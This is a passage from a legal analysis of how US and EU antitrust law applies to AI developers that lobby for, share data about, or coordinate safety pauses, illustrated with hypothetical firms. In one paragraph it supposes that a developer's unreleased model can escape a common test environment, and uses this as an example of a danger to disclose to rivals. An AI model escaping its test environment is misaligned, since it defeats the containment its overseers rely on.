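Safety advocates attacked the bill as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, and would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The bill would also override several state AI laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Hashim thinks the company's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. Even if that is right, the company's motive does not affect immunity,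 and asking the government to override state law is still asking for a government act.

The bill deals with one dangerous model at a time, so it would not pause the industry or excuse an agreement among developers to hold back models that a court had not blocked.

Developers might also try to fix the bill's weakness on evaluators unlawfully. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Alder, Birch and Cedar might respond by agreeing to hire only strict auditors, but the rejected auditors could then accuse them of a boycott, as NSS Labs did in the dispute over software testing. The companies would be safer asking Congress to add licensing to the bill.

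If the bill passed, a developer that lied to Commerce about a competitor's model could lose its immunity once Commerce relied on the lie in court, at least in circuits that are stricter about lies in adjudication than in politics.

### Data for a Senate committee

In March a Senate committee asks how fast training runs are growing. Alder, Birch and Cedar could give a better answer together than separately, and immunity would cover the joint report they sent. The Supreme Court has not decided how far immunity covers the data the firms share with one another while writing the report. The best view is that it covers only the sharing necessary for the petition. The committee may need to know that the largest training runs have tripled in size, but it doesn't need Birch to tell Alder when Birch's next run starts.

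Outside the immunity, competitors can violate section 1 by agreeing to exchange information, even if they never agree on prices or output. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had charged particular customers. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because it tended to keep prices from falling, although each company remained free to charge what it liked. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), the Court clarified that such exchanges are not per se unlawful and that their legality depends on the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged.

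The Second Circuit applied this test in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), in which an employee accused 14 oil companies of sharing salary data to hold down pay. The court was more suspicious of current or future figures than of old ones, and of company-specific figures than of averages. It was also more suspicious of figures that the companies kept from their employees. AI developers do worse than most on the first part of the test because a few companies make the most capable models.

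### Training schedules, computing plans and release dates

Rival firms that exchange release dates can slow an industry without promising each other anything. Suppose Alder can release its next model in April, or save $60 million by working more slowly and releasing it in August. Alder thinks there is an even chance that Birch will release a better model in May, in which case waiting would cost Alder $200 million in lost business. Waiting therefore costs $100 million on average and saves only $60 million, so Alder plans for April.

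At a campaign meeting, a Birch engineer then shows a chart prepared for the Senate committee that puts Birch's next release in September. Alder now knows it can wait until August without losing customers to Birch. If it waits, its customers get the better model four months late, and the campaign has caused the delay even though Congress has done nothing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, names projected release dates and pricing plans as the kinds of information most likely to weaken competition in this way.

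A competitor that knows when a company's training run starts and how long it will last can estimate when the model will be ready. Computing plans show the likely size of the company's next model. They also show how many chips the company will have left to serve its customers, which helps a competitor decide whether to cut prices.

| Information | What a competitor learns | Safer way to support the bill |
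|---|---|---|
| Start date and length of a future training run | When the next model could arrive | Each company gives its own dates to committee staff |
| Chip orders and computing reserved for training | The next model's likely size, and spare capacity to serve customers | An outsider reports a delayed total for a larger group |
| Planned release date | How long it can safely wait | Leave it out |
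| Safety tests on models already released | Little about future competition | Publish them |
| A dangerous ability found in an unreleased model | Possibly how advanced the model is | Share the danger and the remedy, but not the schedule |

The last kind of information is the hardest to handle. If Cedar finds that its new model can escape from a common type of test environment, the others need to know quickly. Cedar can describe the flaw without saying when it will release the model, but a skilled engineer may still infer from that how advanced the model is. Felstead raises the same problem about letting competitors test unreleased models. A court would probably accept some leakage if the warning served a real safety purpose and Cedar had left out everything else.

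An average does little to conceal each company's plans when there are only three companies. Suppose an accountant reports that Alder, Birch and Cedar plan to use an average of 40,000 chips each for their next runs. The total is 120,000, so Alder, which plans to use 30,000, knows the other two plan to use 90,000 between them. If Birch has publicly mentioned 50,000, Alder can work out that Cedar plans to use 40,000.

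Until 2023, the federal antitrust agencies had a safe harbour for health care surveys. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies have withdrawn this guidance, but careful companies can still use it as a starting point. Alder, Birch and Cedar would need at least two more developers to meet its conditions.

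Another safeguard is to let an outsider see everything and publish only its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something similar when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out anything that could speed up other developers. The same method would let Alder, Birch and Cedar each support the bill without showing the others its plans. But the senators could not check most of the evidence, so they would have to trust the evaluator.

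### Publishing the figures instead

Some developers have started to publish data about their progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI released the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later kinds of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in response on 4 December.

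Customers, researchers and officials can also use published figures, and figures for past models reveal less about the next launch than a private schedule would. These disclosures therefore seem much safer than a private exchange, though they could still show a leading company that it can compete less hard. The risk would rise if the companies began publishing the loss they expected their next models to reach, with dates.

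Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic writes that it would expect the numbers to change "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". That wording suggests that Anthropic did not think such coordination had begun, which may help it a little against the subscribers in *Buist*. But a later plaintiff could use the numbers as a baseline, and their lawyer would ask for an explanation if several developers' figures changed together without an obvious technical or legal reason.

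### Testimony and advertising

The three chief executives testify in May. They can plan their arguments together, and immunity covers gloomy forecasts that other experts dispute. Each should prepare separately for questions about unreleased products.

Suppose a senator asks whether Alder will hold its next model until Congress votes. Alder's chief executive can safely say that the company has already decided to wait. But saying that Alder will wait if Birch and Cedar do also makes an offer to their executives, who are sitting at the same table. If both accept, the three companies have probably made a private agreement, and immunity for their testimony would not cover it.

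In June the companies spend $12 million on advertising to win voters' support for the bill. *Noerr* protects the campaign, and would probably protect it even if some ads exaggerated. The companies should still put their own names on the ads, because immunity is less certain for front groups and the public reaction to one may hurt the companies more than a lawsuit would.

They should also be careful about how they split the bill. If each pays in proportion to its subscription revenue, the payments can reveal that revenue to rivals. For example, if Alder has revenue of $3 billion and pays $6 million, while Birch pays $4 million, Alder can calculate that Birch's revenue is $2 billion. Equal payments of $4 million each would avoid this, as would an outside accountant who billed each company separately and kept the amounts secret.

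The ads can criticise Dogwood, a fourth developer that opposes the bill, and Dogwood cannot recover under antitrust law for customers who leave because of that criticism. An ad that asked customers to cancel their Dogwood subscriptions would be riskier, because Justice Black relied partly in *Noerr* on the lack of evidence that the railroads had directly asked anyone to stop dealing with truckers.

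### Four ways to pause

By July the bill is stuck in committee, and the three companies consider slowing down until it passes. Under *Trial Lawyers*, an agreement to slow down would have no immunity, but the ordinary antitrust risk depends on how they arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the main possibilities in a 2023 paper, *Coordinated pausing*. In their scheme, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers are told and stop similar work too. The developers investigate, add safeguards and resume only when they reach set safety thresholds.

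Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which Felstead reviews for antitrust risk.

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to test models, notify one another and pause | High, possibly under the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Substantial, with some argument for the rule of reason |
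| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for doing what the law requires |

Under the mutual-auditor version, Alder must stop when Birch's model fails. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each signed knowing the others would sign the same terms, a court could infer an agreement among them despite their separate contracts, as in *Interstate Circuit*.

Felstead thinks independent tests with no room for discretion might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, by analogy with industries where competitors must cooperate to have a product, as sports teams must agree on rules to play one another. The analogy is weak for AI, because Alder can build and sell a model without Birch's help.

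The mutual-auditor version would be much safer if each contract required a developer to pause only when its own model failed. The auditor could publish a warning about Birch's failure, and Alder and Cedar could decide separately how to react. But this change would remove most of the coordination that Alaga and Schuett wanted, since Alder could keep training a similar model and take Birch's customers.

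In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This promise falls between the voluntary and contractual versions, because OpenAI can stop competing on its own but can hardly assist another company without that company's consent. Felstead points out that carrying out the promise might therefore create an agreement to restrict output. The risk is remote for now, because the charter does not define which projects qualify or when they are close enough.

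A company can also slow down on its own, without asking its competitors to do the same. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, while its chief executive asks Congress to put such a limit into law. Alder could do the same in July, though it would fall somewhat behind Birch and Cedar.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

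On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that cautious companies needed shared rules to avoid falling behind, and cited its own September pause as an example of how caution can put a company at a disadvantage.

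Altman and Brockman need no immunity to express an opinion. But when they ask other companies to agree on a limit, they are addressing competitors, so petitioning immunity would probably not cover any resulting agreement. They also wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. If they meant that government should set the limits, they could make their legal position much safer by asking for a law.

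The proposal is too vague to be much of an agreement yet. It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Adding these details would make it more useful for safety but also easier to attack in court.

Pachocki had suggested a version in which each company would act "individually", as Kaplan describes it, but adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. But if Alder, Birch and Cedar all announced the same limit in the same week, after each had heard the others' plans, a court might not believe that they had chosen it separately. The inference that they had coordinated would be much weaker if they chose different limits at different times and gave different technical reasons.

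Kaplan's reply was more careful than the September endorsements of Amodei's essay. He offered to collaborate on shared measures but did not promise to observe a particular limit. He also wrote that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. It would be hard to argue that he had accepted a limit when he was publicly discussing the drawbacks of basing one on loss.

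Leaving out reinforcement learning affects competition as well as safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, Alder and Birch could still compete hard by improving their models afterwards. A court using the rule of reason might find less harm to customers than under a complete halt, but the limit would also do less to slow dangerous AI. An agreement only on how to measure loss would carry less legal risk, because companies that report loss the same way can still compete for the best result. It would resemble the industry standards that courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

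### Permission before the law passes

Alder, Birch and Cedar could ask for permission to cooperate while they wait, instead of taking the legal risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of research and testing, but much less so of a pause.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. Alder, Birch and Cedar could probably use it to design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or provide their products, so it would not cover a promise to delay releases. Felstead suggests amending it to allow short, reviewable pauses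 in response to specific dangers.

The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. A favourable letter would be useful for joint testing, but it would not bind customers or the department.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is closer to a real exemption. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, and gives participants a defence to antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. It may be the best route to a joint pause without a new law. But the companies would need the support of an administration whose officials rejected the idea in September.

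Congress has considered a new antitrust exemption for AI. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt in September 2026. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrower exemption, based on a 2015 law on cybersecurity threats, for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of advanced models. Felstead supports that draft. The narrower exemption would help Cedar warn the others about a dangerous flaw, but it does not clearly cover a promise to stop training.

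Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose any exemption. They call the companies' request "a ruse" and favour structured safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their suspicion has some basis, since companies that want relief from competition could make this request. But so could a company that fears both an AI disaster and a lawsuit, so the request alone is not evidence of either motive. The terms are better evidence, because an exemption that covers only safety findings, expires soon and leaves out prices and release dates would be of little use to a cartel.

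Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber had asked in November whether ordinary antitrust law could handle an agreement among AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities for safety, or whether such an agreement needed an exemption or guidance. The most common answer was that guidance would help but no exemption was needed. Several experts suggested business review letters. One wanted government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and another thought a standards organisation might be enough.

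The Chamber chose the experts, so the survey does not measure opinion across the profession. In the most useful answer, an expert feared that relying on existing law would invite agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a pause could be lawful under the rule of reason. Guidance might reassure companies that want to test one another's models, but it cannot change what counts as a benefit under the Sherman Act.

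The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and on 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The old guidelines would not have helped Alder, Birch and Cedar much. One safe harbour required a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, and another required at least three comparable research efforts by independent competitors.

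### Obeying the pause

Congress passes the bill in September, and the three companies stop their largest training runs on 1 October. They need no immunity for doing so. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent control law violated the Sherman Act by fixing prices. The Supreme Court held that the law did not involve the agreement that section 1 requires, because the city had imposed the limits and the landlords only had to obey.

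The companies could still face antitrust liability if they agreed to do more than the law required. Suppose the law bans runs that use more than 100,000 chips. If the three agree to stay below 80,000 to leave a margin for error, the lower limit comes from their agreement rather than the law. The same would be true if they agreed to stop on 1 August because everyone expected the bill to pass, or to keep observing the limit after the 18 months ended.

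The companies may be more tempted to coordinate when the law is unclear, for example about whether it covers a training run divided between two data centres. Each company can take its own legal advice and act cautiously. All three can also ask the responsible agency to rule that divided runs count, since that request is another petition. But they should not promise one another to avoid such runs while they wait for an answer.

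### Petitions to other governments

A U.S. pause would do little to slow developers elsewhere, so Alder, Birch and Cedar also ask Britain, Japan and the European Union to adopt the same limit. American customers might sue over these requests if the foreign laws delayed products sold in the United States. Federal courts disagree about whether petitioning immunity covers requests to foreign governments.

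*Occidental Petroleum v. Buttes Gas & Oil* (1971) arose from competing oil concessions in the Persian Gulf, Occidental's from the small state of Umm al-Quwain and Buttes's from neighbouring Sharjah. When Sharjah claimed waters that included part of Occidental's area, Occidental accused Buttes of encouraging the claim to take the oil. A federal court in California held that *Noerr* did not apply, because the doctrine protected the American political process and the right to petition the American government. Buttes won anyway under the act of state doctrine, which generally stops American courts from questioning the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory.

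The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *Coastal States Marketing v. Hunt* (1983). After Libya nationalised the Hunt family's oil interests, the Hunts sued or threatened to sue companies that bought the oil, including in foreign courts. Coastal States, one of the buyers, claimed that the Hunts had violated the Sherman Act. The court ruled for the Hunts, holding that immunity covers petitions to foreign governments. It reasoned that *Noerr* had interpreted the Sherman Act, so the immunity was not limited to petitions the First Amendment protects. It also saw no reason why conduct that is lawful in the United States should be evidence of an antitrust violation when it happens abroad.

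The disagreement therefore also comes from uncertainty about what *Noerr* rests on. A request to the Japanese parliament has a weaker claim to protection if the basis is the First Amendment, but the location matters much less if *Noerr* is a reading of the Sherman Act. The Fifth Circuit's view seems better, because asking Japan for a law restrains trade no more than asking Congress does, and Japanese officials can also refuse. But companies sued in California should expect a plaintiff to cite *Occidental*, especially since the Ninth Circuit bases petitioning immunity directly on the First Amendment.

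The act of state doctrine would not always protect the firms. In *W.S. Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990), a company accused a competitor of bribing Nigerian officials to win a contract. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, even though the facts might embarrass Nigeria's government, because deciding the case did not require a ruling on whether Nigeria's act was valid.

The Justice Department and the FTC sided with the Fifth Circuit in their 2017 *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation*, saying they would treat genuine petitions to foreign governments the same way as petitions in the United States. Federal enforcement over such a petition is therefore unlikely, but the guidelines do not bind courts, customers or state attorneys general. Lawyers can reduce the remaining risk by keeping a separate record of each foreign petition, following local lobbying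 laws, and making sure nobody trades a promise about releases in one country for support in another.

### A French minister's encouragement

Foreign governments may also encourage the companies to act before any law passes. European law gives them little protection if they agree to do so, as French beef farmers discovered. In 2001, beef prices had collapsed over fears about mad cow disease, and farmers were blockading slaughterhouses. Pressed by the French agriculture minister to reach a deal, federations representing farmers and slaughterers agreed on 24 October to minimum prices for certain cattle and a temporary halt to beef imports.

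The European Commission warned the federations that the agreement appeared unlawful. They told the Commission that the agreement would end in November, but secretly continued it by word of mouth. In April 2003 the Commission fined six federations a total of €16.68 million. It reduced the slaughterers' fines because of the minister's pressure, but did not accept that pressure as a defence. The EU courts later lowered several fines but upheld the finding that the agreement was illegal.

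EU competition law excuses companies when a national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete. Encouragement is not enough, even from a minister dealing with a real crisis. American law similarly did not excuse the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, although officials had tolerated their gasoline purchases. The 2017 guidelines also distinguish a foreign government that compels conduct under threat of severe penalties from one that only approves of it.

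Suppose a French minister invites Alder, Birch and Cedar to Paris in July and urges them to withhold new models from Europe until parliament votes on a pause. Each company can decide on its own to wait. But if they promise one another at the meeting to wait, the Commission can fine each of them up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €3 billion for a company with revenue of €30 billion. The minister's encouragement would at best reduce the fine.
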